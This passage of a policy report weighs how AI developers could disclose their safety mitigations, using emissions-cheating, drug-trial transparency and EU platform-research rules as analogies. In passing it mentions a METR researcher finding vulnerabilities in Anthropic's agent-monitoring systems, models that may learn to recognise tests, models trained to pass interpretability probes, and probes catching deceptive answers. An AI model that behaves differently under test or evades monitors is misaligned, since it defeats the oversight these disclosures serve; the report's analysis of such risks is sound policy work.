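| Capabilities | Shows how dangerous internal models may be and how fast they are improving | Reveals business strategy, and may encourage rivals to race | Tell regulators first, then publish after a short delay or in less exact terms |
| Usage | Shows what the models do and how long they work without supervision | Reveals how the company works, or attracts criticism | Publish summaries and give details to trusted third parties |
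| Safety mitigations | Reassures outsiders and helps experts find weaknesses | Helps attackers or misaligned models evade safeguards | Publish summaries and send sensitive documents through secure channels |
| Governance | Shows who can use the models and how staff can raise concerns | May discourage a company from looking for problems it would have to publish | Publish summaries and let outsiders review the rest in confidence |

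They would ask which mitigations a company uses, how it has tested them, and how its models score on tests for misalignment. They would not ask how the company built a mitigation, even though they consider most information on alignment practices safe to share. They would also ask what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, which would reveal something about how carefully a company trains its models but little about its methods.

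David Rein, who works at METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This example of what a knowledgeable outsider can add supports giving experts access to safeguards, but it doesn't show that he could have found the same flaws from a written description alone.

### What carmakers have to file

Car regulators have tried asking for both results and construction details. For decades, US law has required manufacturers to list every device, including software, that can change how a car's emission controls work. They must justify each device and state what it senses and controls. Défense Terre's *Strengthening the Regulation of Defeat Devices in the European Union* (2016) explains that companies therefore cannot decide for themselves whether a device is suspicious enough to report.

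Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests by selling diesel cars that ran cleanly in the laboratory but switched to a different mode on the road, where they emitted more than 40 times the permitted pollution. In *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Nash note that the cheating went undetected for nearly seven years, and that makers of lorry engines had done the same thing in the 1990s. They conclude that a rule about results can only be as effective as the test used to measure them.

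The case also shows the risk of relying on filings. About 590,000 cars were involved, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, and US rules required Volkswagen to declare the software in all of them. Biodiesel Magazine's *US EPA busts VW on diesel emissions cheat device, VW responds* reports that independent researchers at West Virginia University raised concerns after analysing the cars' emissions. Volkswagen admitted what it had done after regulators demanded an explanation. Défense Terre blames the scandal partly on the EU's failure to require a similar declaration before 2016, but the US case suggests that requiring one would not have been enough to prevent it.

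The filing duty became more useful once regulators had test results to compare with the filings. EHS Today's *Fiat Chrysler Accused of Clean Air Act Violations by EPA* reports that regulators later accused the company of leaving software out of its applications for Jeep and Ram models. California's regulator credited the enhanced testing that followed the Volkswagen case with finding the software. Leaving it out was itself a violation, so officials could act without proving that the software was an illegal cheating device.

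AI regulators could adapt this duty. A developer would list every setting or component that changes a model's safeguards in particular circumstances, and explain why each is there. If the virology company turned its filter off for large customers, it would have to report this, and a tester with a large customer's account could catch the omission if it didn't.

The comparison with Volkswagen is limited because its engineers wrote the software that recognised the test, whereas a language model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. A developer cannot declare behaviour it does not know about, so regulators would need other evidence of that risk.

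### When only the regulator sees the detail

Most of the objections about attackers and rivals are much weaker if the developer tells only a regulator how it built a mitigation. Drug companies already tell regulators in confidence how they make a medicine. Theft is still a risk, especially if one office holds descriptions of every leading developer's filters. A regulator could reduce that risk by reading the most sensitive details on the developer's premises instead of keeping a copy.

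Careful drafting can deal with most of the worry about outdated lists. Défense Terre recommends making manufacturers responsible for supplying whatever officials need to judge a device, so that regulators don't have to rewrite a list each time the technology changes. US regulators combine a broad duty of this kind with sample reports that show how much detail they expect. The AI Office could publish a sample description of refusal training, which would help settle what the EU code means by "detailed". It would have to make clear that the sample illustrates the expected level of detail, not good design, or companies might copy the training described.

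The risk that officials reward form over effect remains in full and may even grow, because no outsider can point out when a thick file has led a regulator to overrate a weak safeguard. One way to reduce this risk is to ask how a mitigation was built only where the answer helps to interpret a result. Officials could ask the virology company whether it had trained on its test questions, which languages it had left out, and what it had tried and rejected. The answers would reveal more about the chatbot's safety than a general description of its training.

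Confidential filing also removes some of the benefits of disclosure. It would do almost nothing to help outsiders improve a method, because university researchers couldn't see the files. A regulator that read several companies' files might notice that all of them had neglected the same languages, and could warn the industry without naming anyone, but only if its staff had the expertise to spot the problem.

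Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that reports on internal models are hard to verify, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. The same risk did not stop Volkswagen from cheating for years. A regulator that receives an account of how a mitigation was built therefore needs a way to check parts of it, such as access to training records or to the model itself.

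### Checking the model from the inside

Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot that would let a verifier check a safety claim without taking away the model or its training data. The developer makes a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons. Alongside the usual refusal rates, it supplies three kinds of evidence:

- a probe that predicts from the model's internal signals whether a prompt will lead it to refuse
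- an experiment that identifies parts of the model whose removal makes it stop refusing
- a comparison showing that the mechanism appeared during safety training and not during pre-training

The verifier repeats the work inside a secure computing environment and publishes the outcome even if the check fails. An independent body sets the minimum standards beforehand, such as a probe score of at least 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A fixed limit on computing power keeps the cost down.

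For the virology chatbot, the pilot's comparison could help confirm the claim that refusal training produced the refusals. A regulator would still need the written account to learn who wrote the 12,000 requests and which languages they covered.

There is some evidence that looking inside a model can help detect deceptive answers. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The researchers had access to the models' weights and internal signals, which independent verifiers do not normally get under current rules.

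Seth and Sankarapu take seriously the objection that this evidence could be as fragile as a behaviour test. A probe might give the same reading every time without measuring what makes the model safe, and a developer could train a model to pass the probe. They reply that three independent kinds of evidence are harder to fake than one. They also admit that a method for finding the parts of a model responsible for refusal could help someone disable them. They say they would substantially revise their position if pilots showed that the internal evidence was no better than well-designed behaviour tests at telling safe models from deceptive ones.

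According to Seth and Sankarapu, probes and smaller experiments are feasible in secure environments for models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but full experiments on models with more than 405 billion are not. The part of the pilot that would reveal most about how a company made its model safe, the comparison before and after training, is also not feasible for now, partly because it requires access to the base model, which developers guard closely.

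## What happened when drug regulators opened their files

Drug companies guard their manufacturing methods much as AI developers guard their training, and regulators have always helped them. Until 2010, most regulators also kept the full reports of drug trials secret. Europe then opened those reports to the public, and Canada later did the same. Researchers who gained access found that some drugs looked much better in medical journals than in the regulators' files.

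### What a drug company has to file

A company that wants to sell a new medicine must first send regulators a dossier. Regulators in Europe, the United States, Japan and elsewhere use the same five-part layout: administrative papers, summaries, manufacturing, laboratory and animal studies, and trials in people. In the manufacturing part, the company explains how it makes the drug and checks each batch. This is the closest equivalent to details of how an AI developer builds a mitigation. The trials provide the evidence that the drug works.

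Companies describe each trial in a clinical study report, which contains the protocol (the plan written before the trial began), the statistical methods, the results and the side effects. According to *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012), these reports run to hundreds or thousands of pages. A journal article on the same trial may be ten pages long.

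Before 2010, outsiders rarely saw a study report. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) maintained that the Freedom of Information Act did not cover trial data. Health Canada released such data only if the company agreed, as *Quality and Quantity of Information in Summary Basis of Decision Documents* explains. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the whole EU, generally refused too. Wieseler, McGauran and colleagues (2012) report in *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* that their institute, which evaluates treatments in Germany, asked the EMA in 2007 for reports on an inhaled insulin after the manufacturer had refused to provide them. The EMA also refused.

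The FDA released its own reviewers' assessments of drug trials, either on its website or in reply to freedom of information requests. The assessments had gaps. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* reports that the FDA left out the average improvement in nine trials where the drug had failed to beat a placebo. But the assessments were good enough to compare with what companies and academics had published.

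### Half the trials were positive, but nearly all the articles were

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared FDA files with journal publications for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. Companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use in an application and specify in advance how they will measure success. The FDA's files therefore included the failures, and a company could not switch to a more flattering measure after seeing the results.

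| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51%. A doctor who read every published article would have seen 51 trials, of which 48 appeared positive, or 94%.

Missing trials account for about half of this difference. If the journals had omitted the same 23 trials but described the others as the FDA did, 37 of the remaining 51 (73%) would have been positive. The rest came from the 11 trials that the FDA did not consider positive but the articles presented as positive. Each of these articles highlighted a different measure from the main one the company had chosen in advance. Nine did not report the original measure.

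The drugs also looked more effective to doctors reading the journals than they were. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's effect as the average difference in scores between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores varied. The overall effect was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. The drugs still worked better than a placebo on average. The researchers could not determine whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them.

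People who read system cards are in a similar position to those doctors. If the virology company tested its filter in ten ways and published only the three best results, every figure could be correct and the card would still be misleading. The AI Office has a better chance of noticing the omission, because signatories of the EU code must send it all the relevant results.

Reporting later improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported seven of the 15 negative trials (47%), compared with 11% for the older drugs by the same study's count. Published results exaggerated the newer drugs' effect by 0.05, down from 0.10 for the older ones. Rules introduced in 2005 and 2007, which required companies to register trials publicly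 and report results, may have helped, but the study could not isolate the cause.

### The long effort to get the Tamiflu reports

Governments stockpiled the flu drug Tamiflu in case of a pandemic. The United States had spent nearly $1.5 billion on it before the 2009 swine flu outbreak, and Pulse, a magazine for British doctors, reported that the UK spent almost £424 million on about 40 million doses. Health agencies expected the drug to prevent complications such as pneumonia and keep people out of hospital.

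Doshi and colleagues traced most of these expectations to a single 2003 article, which combined ten trials by the manufacturer, Roche. The FDA knew of the same trials but had reached the opposite conclusion. It required Tamiflu's label to state that the drug had not been shown to reduce complications, and cited Roche for claiming otherwise. Other parts of the US government continued to claim that it did, so the FDA's correct judgement had little effect even though it was on the label.

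Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, accepted the 2003 finding on complications in its 2006 review. In 2009, after a critic questioned the evidence, Cochrane challenged the finding, and its reviewers asked Roche for the underlying data. That December, Roche publicly promised full reports on the ten trials "within the coming days". It then supplied about 3,200 pages, which covered only parts of the reports.

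Over the next year and a half, Roche gave several reasons for not sending the rest. It complained that the reviewers had refused to sign a confidentiality agreement, which would have barred them from revealing that it existed. It doubted their independence. Later it wrote, "You have all the detail you need", and argued that weighing a drug's benefits and risks was a job for regulators.

The reviewers made more progress with the EMA. They asked it for the reports in January 2011, two months after it changed its access policy, and within about four months they had 16 reports totalling 25,453 pages. But Roche had never sent the EMA the full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because the EMA had not asked for them. Researchers who won access to the AI Office's files could find similar gaps, since developers send the Office detailed descriptions of their mitigations only on request.

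Roche and GlaxoSmithKline, which makes a similar drug called Relenza, eventually released full reports. Cochrane's *Tamiflu and Relenza* puts the total at more than 160,000 pages of regulatory documents. Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, used 107 study reports to reach these conclusions about Tamiflu:

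- In adults, it shortened symptoms from 7 days to 6.3.
- It had no significant effect on how many people went to hospital.
- It reduced pneumonia that patients reported themselves, but not significantly in the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form.
- It made about one in 28 adults nauseous and one in 22 vomit who would not otherwise have done so.

The trials did not settle whether the drug prevented complications, partly because none had defined pneumonia. Doshi and colleagues also learned from the reports that patients had suffered serious adverse events in trials whose published articles did not mention any.

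Many health authorities were unconvinced. According to a timeline by Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM), Roche called the analysis flawed, the US Centers for Disease Control kept recommending Tamiflu, and England's chief medical officer rejected the findings as not applicable. The drug's defenders pointed out that most people in the trials were healthy and had mild flu, so the trials could not show whether it helped the severely ill. This objection is reasonable, since a lack of proof that Tamiflu prevents hospital admissions does not prove that it fails to. Both sides could now check the same documents, though they still disagreed.

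### How the EMA changed its mind

The EMA's change of policy began with a complaint to the European Ombudsman. Researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Denmark had asked the EMA in June 2007 for study reports and protocols on two anti-obesity drugs, orlistat and rimonabant, and the EMA had refused.

Some of the EMA's arguments against releasing the reports could equally be made against disclosing AI filings. It said competitors could use the reports to develop similar drugs, and that it already published its own assessments. It considered evaluating medicines its own task and "not a shared responsibility with the general public". It also objected to the workload, because the papers on one of the drugs filled about 500 volumes of 300 to 400 pages each.

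The researchers replied that companies already sent trial protocols to every doctor taking part, so the protocols were unlikely to contain trade secrets. They admitted they could not prove that access would save lives, because the evidence was in the files they were asking to see. Anyone who asks for a Model Report today has the same difficulty showing a public interest.

In October 2009, the Ombudsman's staff inspected the documents and found nothing about the drugs' composition and no other commercial secrets. The Ombudsman recommended in May 2010 that the EMA release them or explain convincingly why it could not, and the EMA agreed that August. By then rimonabant had been off the European market for nearly two years.

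The Ombudsman can only make recommendations, but the EMA went further than this case required. In late 2010 it announced that anyone could request documents on a drug once the agency had reached a decision on it. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman applauds European Medicines Agency's adoption of new transparency policy* (2010) links the change to this complaint and another about the side effects of an acne drug.

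### Publishing without a request

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) then began publishing trial documents without waiting for a request, under Policy 0070. The policy covers applications made since January 2015, and the first documents appeared in October 2016. According to its *Clinical data publication*, the EMA publishes the clinical overview and summary, the study reports, and the protocols and statistical methods attached to them. It does this even when it rejects a drug or the company withdraws its application. The manufacturing part of the dossier stays confidential.

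Companies propose what to black out and must justify any passage they want to withhold as a commercial secret. The EMA reviews these proposals and generally does not accept that clinical data are commercially confidential. It aims to publish within 60 days of the European Commission's decision on the drug.

The EMA suspended the policy in December 2018 to free up staff while it moved from London to Amsterdam, as Ropes & Gray's *Relaunch of the EMA's Policy on the Proactive Publication of Clinical Data* (2023) explains. It resumed publication for Covid-19 medicines in 2020, but for other new drugs only in September 2023. In Quigley's *Clinical data publication* (2024), the EMA proposed extending the policy to all new applications except those for generics and similar copies. Instem, which sells services to drug makers, reports in *Navigating the New EMA Policy 0070 Step 2* that this extension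 began in May 2025.

The gap of nearly five years shows how easily a regulator can drop this kind of work when short of staff. The EMA could suspend Policy 0070 without outside approval because the policy was its own and not required by law.

### Canada's law and the US pilot

Canada opened its files by changing the law. *Transparency too little, too late?* explains that the Food and Drugs Act lets the government decide by regulation when a company's information stops being confidential. Under regulations from 2019, most clinical information in a dossier stops being confidential once Health Canada has made its decision, and the department then publishes it. The regulations exempt tests and methods that only the manufacturer uses.

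In January 2018, the FDA announced a pilot that would publish parts of the study reports for up to nine newly approved drugs, if their makers agreed. It published documents on only one, a prostate cancer drug called Erleada, and ended the pilot in 2020. *A 10-year update to the principles for clinical trial data sharing* notes that the FDA still has no policy of sharing study reports and encourages companies to release them, on the grounds that it would be difficult in practice for the agency to do so itself.

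### What the EU's top court decided

Drug companies fought the EMA's policy in court. AbbVie sued after the EMA decided in 2013 to release three study reports on the company's anti-inflammatory drug Humira, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on own-initiative inquiry OI/3/2014/FOR*. Two later cases reached the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. In one, PTC Therapeutics tried to stop the EMA from giving a competitor a study report on Translarna, PTC's drug for a rare disease. In the other, MSD and a related company objected to the release of toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine.

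The EMA had already blacked out some passages, but the companies argued that it should have presumed the entire reports were confidential. Advocate General Hogan, one of the court's advisers, took their side in September 2019, according to Kelly and Ewert (2019) in *Clinical Trial Data Are Presumptively Confidential, Opines EU Advocate General*.

The court ruled against the companies in January 2020. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) sets out its reasoning in three main steps:

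1. An EU body may rely on a general presumption of confidentiality for some kinds of document, but it does not have to. It can always examine the document itself.
2. A company that objects must identify the passages that would harm it and explain how. A general warning that someone might misuse the data is not enough, and PTC should have given its explanation before the EMA decided.
3. The exception for unfinished decisions did not apply, because the EMA had already finished assessing the drugs. Any future applications for generic versions would be separate decisions.

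The virology company therefore could not insist on keeping its whole Model Report secret just by calling it a trade secret. It would have to justify withholding each passage, although it could also cite the confidentiality duty in Article 78 of the AI Act. The ruling gives regulators more freedom to publish but does not require them to, so it is less useful to a researcher whose request the Commission wants to refuse. The presumption is optional, and the Commission could still use it, as it did for X's risk report.

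Not all national regulators in the EU had followed the EMA's example. *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU* (Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk, 2023) cites a study from 2018 and 2019 in which the German, Finnish and Polish regulators refused access to study reports on drugs they had approved themselves.

### Who uses the files, and what it costs

Access on request has been slow. Doshi and Jefferson (2016), in *Open data 5 years on*, describe 12 requests they made to the EMA between 2011 and 2015. The EMA initially refused four, but reversed three of those refusals on appeal. The nine requests it had finished answering took a median of 43 weeks, and the slowest took 186 weeks. The EMA redacted ten of the 11 sets of documents it sent, mostly to hide the identities of patients and researchers. Doshi and Jefferson still judged that eight of the 12 requests had been fully met.

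By then the EMA had released more than two million pages on request. It had started in 2010 with five employees who handled requests alongside other work, and by 2014 it had a full-time team of 12. According to slides by the European Medicines Agency (2023), it published 206,771 pages from 46 Covid-19 procedures under Policy 0070 in 2022, or about 4,500 pages per procedure. Users downloaded documents 57,428 times.

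Most of the pages released on request went to drug companies, not academics. Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk cite an EMA survey in which industry users said they read the published reports partly to compare themselves with other companies and track competitors. The companies that went to court were therefore right that rivals would read their reports, but they could not show that this would harm them.

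Very little of the published material was a commercial secret. In the first year of Policy 0070, the EMA published more than 3,000 documents on 50 medicines, and commercial redactions affected 0.01% of the pages. That figure excludes redactions to protect patients, which can make a report less useful. Researchers had also hoped for anonymised data on individual patients, but by 2023 the EMA had not begun the planned second phase that would have released it.

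### Publishing the evidence but not the recipe

European and Canadian regulators made public the evidence that a drug works but kept its manufacturing process secret. The table shows what a similar division might look like for AI.

| In a drug dossier | Closest equivalent for an AI mitigation | Can the public read the drug version? |
|---|---|---|
| Active ingredient and dose | The kind of mitigation | Yes, on the label |
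| Trial protocol | The plan for a test, written in advance | Yes, for many newer drugs in the EU and Canada |
| Full trial results | All test results, including failures | Yes, for many newer drugs in the EU and Canada |
| Data on individual patients | Individual test conversations | Generally not |
| Manufacturing process | Training data, rewards and filter design | No |

Under these rules, the virology company would have to publish how it tested its refusal training and filter, along with every result. It could keep its 12,000 dangerous requests and the filter's code private. The public would learn far more about how well the mitigations work than it does from most system cards, but little about how the company built them.

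The Tamiflu reports show that this line is hard to draw. Jefferson and colleagues found that the placebos in the trials may have contained active substances. A placebo that causes side effects makes the drug look safer than it is. The reviewers therefore needed to know what was in the placebos to interpret the trials, even though a list of ingredients sounds like manufacturing information. Similarly, readers of the virology company's test results need to know that it had trained the chatbot on most of the attacks. A rule modelled on drug regulation would have to count that fact as part of the test results.

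Secrecy about how a product is made also does less damage in medicine than it would in AI. A pharmacologist who doesn't know how Tamiflu is manufactured still knows which molecule it contains and can study that molecule in a laboratory, whereas an AI researcher who knows only that a chatbot has had refusal training has nothing comparable to study.

Drug companies have less reason than AI developers to resist disclosure, partly because they have patents. A drug company has to describe its invention publicly to get a patent, and in return it can stop others from selling the drug, usually until 20 years after the application. EU law also gives it a period in which rivals cannot use its trial data to get their own versions approved, even if those data are public. AI developers mostly rely on secrecy instead.

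### No licence, no standard test and little time

Drug regulators can demand so much information because a company cannot sell its drug without their approval. An AI developer in the EU needs no such approval. It could be fined for a poor Model Report some months after release, but that is a weaker threat than being kept off the market until the file is complete.

Approval also gives drug regulators a natural date for opening their files. The Court of Justice was able to dismiss the concern about disclosing files before a decision is final because the EMA had already made its decision. The AI Office never makes such a final decision, and it could argue that it is still supervising a model for as long as people use it. A model's release date could serve as the disclosure date instead, as it already does for California's transparency reports.

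AI developers also have no agreed way to report a test. International guidelines for drug trial reports specify the headings, including one for how the company assigned patients to each treatment. Turner and colleagues could combine 74 trials because every one compared a drug with a placebo and had a main measure chosen in advance. The EU code lists what a Model Report must cover, but each company picks its own tests and decides what counts as a dangerous answer. Researchers who obtained Model Reports from ten companies would therefore struggle to tell whose refusal training was best.

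Officials may also find it harder to notice when a company changes its measure after seeing the results. The FDA receives a trial's plan before the trial begins. SB 53 does not require developers to register their tests in advance, and under the EU code, the Model Report can present a test's method and results together.

AI models are also superseded faster than drugs. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months. A researcher who requested documents on Fable 5 when it came out in June 2026 and waited 43 weeks, as was typical at the EMA, would have received them in April 2027. Turner and colleagues could use files on drugs that the FDA had approved up to 20 years earlier, because patients were still taking them. An old file on an AI model would be useful mainly if the developer still trained its models the same way. Publication within 60 days, the EMA's target under Policy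 0070, would suit AI much better than access on request.

The risks of publishing also differ. The main risk of releasing a study report is that someone will identify a patient, which officials can usually prevent by removing names, dates and other personal details. A report on the virology chatbot might contain little personal information, but it could include the wording of an attack that got past the filter. Officials would probably have to redact much more than 0.01% of the pages.

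They would probably have far fewer pages to read, however, because even Anthropic's 319-page system card for Fable 5 is much shorter than the files the EMA published for each Covid-19 procedure. It would be harder to find people qualified to judge which sentences would help an attacker.

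## Ways to let researchers see more

European drug regulators could publish whole trial reports after blacking out a few passages. Redacting a Model Report this way would be harder, because an attacker might want the same passages as a safety researcher. But a regulator can share what it knows without releasing the file, or release the file only to certain readers or at a later date.

### Reports that combine companies' filings

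Starting on 1 January 2027, OES must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents that gives totals instead of documents. SB 53, as posted on the legal website Counsel Stack, requires the information to be "anonymized and aggregated." An earlier draft would have had the attorney general publish one summary of incidents and whistleblower reports, according to the California Assembly analysis of July 2025. The final law splits this work between OES and the attorney general.

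The OES report will be public, but it will probably contain little about mitigations. Developers don't have to tell OES which safeguard failed, and OES decided that even the Hugging Face intrusion did not qualify as a critical safety incident. The first report may list at most two incidents.

The AI Office could write a much more useful report from the Model Reports it receives. For example, it might say: "Nine developers have models that can answer advanced virology questions. All nine use refusal training, and seven add an output filter. Four covered fewer than five languages in their refusal data, and three tested their models on attacks they had also trained on." This would show which kinds of mitigation the industry uses and some of how companies built them. Researchers would learn that limited language coverage is a common problem worth studying, without the report revealing to attackers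 which chatbots have it.

The main objection is that few companies build these models. The chairs of the EU code's safety chapter assumed only five to 15. If the AI Office reported that one developer had no output filter, rivals could probably identify it by testing each chatbot. Officials could leave out any figure that applies to fewer than three companies, but that would remove some of the most interesting findings.

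### Publication after a delay

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to publish their yearly risk assessments and outside audits. Publication can come long after filing. X published a redacted version of its first risk report about 14 months after sending it to the European Commission. Charnock and colleagues suggest a shorter delay for some information about models that companies use internally, such as how those models relate to the public ones. Regulators and auditors would get this information first.

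Under a similar rule for AI, the virology company could send its full file to the AI Office when it releases the chatbot, and the public could read it two years later. The file could contain answers to all four questions, including how the company built its refusal training. Officials would still black out anything that remained dangerous.

A two-year delay is long for this industry, and it may still not protect a filter if the company trained the filter's replacement on the same data. The rule could instead require publication when the company stops using a method. This would be safer, but a company could postpone publication indefinitely by keeping a small part of the old method in use, so the rule would also need a deadline.

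Companies might also write less candidly if they knew rivals would eventually read their files. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the platforms' published documents legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. This is consistent with that concern, but nobody knows whether the platforms would have written more plainly if the documents had been confidential.

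Long, dull documents are still useful if readers can search them. Scott and Jahangir's outlet, Tech Policy Press, built a public library of DSA reports that works with AI assistants and gives page references to the originals. A researcher could use a similar library to find every mention of refusal training in hundreds of Model Reports, though it would not contain details that a company's lawyers had removed.

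### Access for vetted researchers

Article 40 of the DSA gives approved researchers a right to data that platforms do not publish. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from Ireland's media regulator, notes that researchers previously depended on platforms' voluntary schemes. The process now has four steps:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the regulator in her own country or to the one where the platform has its EU base.
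2. The regulator in the platform's country decides whether she qualifies.
3. If she does, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data.
4. The platform provides the data, for instance through a secure computing environment.

*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS on the conditions researchers must meet to get platform data under the Act. Researchers must belong to an academic institution, have no commercial interest in the work and meet strict data security standards. They must study a systemic risk and need data they cannot get elsewhere. They do not have to be based in the EU, but they must apply separately for each platform.

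The early results are poor. The portal opened in October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In mid-September, Bruns wrote that regulators had still not approved any application.

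*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a rejected application for TikTok data to study paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The researchers applied on the day the portal opened and were rejected about 80 working days later for failing five of the seven criteria. They had not even proved that they worked at a university, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator.

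Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame because they applied before regulators had published guidance. They advise future applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Many researchers lack such help. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a vicious circle in which researchers need data to win grants and need grants to pay for data applications.

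Letting companies decide which researchers get access is faster but less consistent. A post on Bruns's Snurblog reports that X rejects about three quarters of the applications it handles itself, while TikTok approves about three quarters of those it handles.

### Could Article 40 reach ChatGPT?

Researchers may already be able to use Article 40 of the DSA to ask about one AI product, ChatGPT. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large online search engines in August 2026. The DSA's extra duties apply four months after a service is listed, so OpenAI's should begin around December. Article 40 covers research into whether a service's mitigations work, as well as into the risks.

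Goanta and Iamnitchi asked for TikTok's internal guidelines on enforcing its rules. The closest equivalent at OpenAI would be its internal policy on what ChatGPT should refuse, which could reveal part of how the company built its refusal training. But the Commission listed ChatGPT as a search engine, so OpenAI might argue that Article 40 covers only ChatGPT's search functions. A company can also object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

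Article 40 does not cover the virology company unless its chatbot has about 45 million monthly users in the EU. A similar right in the AI Act would let the researcher in Vienna read the company's account of its refusal training, perhaps within months of release. She could answer all four questions for herself, but the public would learn only what she was allowed to publish.

The main objection is the risk of leaks, since one stolen laptop could expose several companies' filters. Article 40 provides no evidence on this yet, because regulators had approved nobody by September. Secrecy also makes the research harder to trust. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that other scientists cannot easily check a result if only the original team may see the data. They suggest new forms of peer review for sensitive work.

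### Supervised reading rooms

A regulator could reduce the risk of leaks by letting researchers read files only in a supervised room or on a secure computer system. *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, by the Croatian regulator HAKOM, explains that the DSA's rules already provide for secure processing environments. The rules also require documentation of how the data is organised and how it has changed, and such documentation would help researchers understand a company's training records.

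In such a room, the researcher from Vienna could read the virology company's full file soon after release, including the languages in its refusal data and the filter's blocking threshold. She could take notes but not copies, and officials would check the notes before she left. She might then publish a finding that pairing dangerous requests with similar harmless ones had reduced unnecessary refusals, without naming the missing languages. The public would learn what kind of mitigation the company used, roughly how it was made and how well it worked.

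Officials would also have less to redact, because they would be checking perhaps three pages of notes instead of a 300-page file. But they cannot check what a researcher remembers, and she might later work for a rival of the developer whose files she read. Barring researchers from joining AI companies for a year or two would help, though it would put off many of the young researchers best qualified to read the files.

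METR's work at Anthropic is the closest test so far of whether outsiders can learn much this way. METR learned a great deal from internal data, but Anthropic decided how much of the evidence to publish. A reading room would therefore work better if officials checked the notes and the company could only advise them.

### Standard forms

SB 53 sets no standards for what companies disclose, which makes their reports hard to compare. Charnock and colleagues propose questions about internal models that could be a starting point, but these questions do not cover how a company built its mitigations.

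A form for mitigations could add a few questions about this. The virology company might fill it in like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Kinds of mitigation | Refusal training, output filter |
| Languages in the refusal data | English, Spanish, Mandarin |
| Share of test attacks also used in training | 75% |
| Successful attacks among those not used in training | 4 of 500 |
| Share of replies to vaccine researchers that the filter blocks | Not measured at the current limit |

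The last answer shows an advantage of forms, because in an ordinary report the company could leave out the measurement and a reader might not notice. Companies could file the form when they release a model, giving the regulator the full version and the public a version without the languages. Officials could also add up the answers for a combined report, which they can't easily do if every company writes about different things.

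Companies may work towards good answers instead of good safeguards, especially once the questions are out of date. Charnock and colleagues want companies to report benchmark scores for each major update to an internal model, or every 90 days if that is sooner. They acknowledge that some of these tests are expensive to run and that the best models may soon score too high for the results to be informative. The code's chairs recommended reviewing the safety chapter regularly, such as every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. A form would probably need to change more often.

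### Listing every change to a framework

Zhu proposes that developers list each material change to a commitment in their safety framework and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. California already requires a justification for material changes, and the EU code requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A vague summary can satisfy both, and Zhu found that companies' own accounts do not fully identify most changes.

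Suppose the virology company drops a promise to have outsiders attack its biology filter before each release. Under the current rules, it might write that it had "updated its approach to external testing". Under Zhu's proposal, it would have to write that it had removed the promise and that this weakened the framework. Anyone could read the list on the day the new version came out, and it would risk leaking little where the framework is already public. But the list would cover only what a company promises to do about a risk, and perhaps which kinds of mitigation it promises to use. It would not show how the company built those mitigations or how well they work.

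Some evidence suggests that itemising changes helps. Across eight revisions, companies that listed more separate changes tended to leave fewer changes unidentified, with a correlation of −0.58, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation with the number of words was −0.24, so writing more seems to help less than listing more. Eight revisions are too few to be confident about either figure.

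Zhu warns that companies might comply in form only, for instance by marking every edit without pointing out the important ones. Requiring both a marked-up copy and a short list of the important changes would make this harder. The list would also help the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028. As Zhu points out, an auditor who reads only the current framework accepts every unannounced change as the new standard.

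### Finding people to do the work

Most of these designs need officials who can tell a harmless technical detail from a dangerous one. The chairs of the code's safety chapter wanted 200 people to implement the AI Act. In the statement on the Future of Life Institute site, they urged the Commission to recruit as UK AISI does, with its own head-hunters, higher pay and faster hiring. They also recommended a unit to follow technical trends, which would be well placed to write combined reports and keep a standard form up to date.

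The chairs wanted the AI Office to use what it learns from companies in its work with other governments, while respecting trade secrets. This could help foreign regulators ask better questions, but it would not give university researchers access to the filings.

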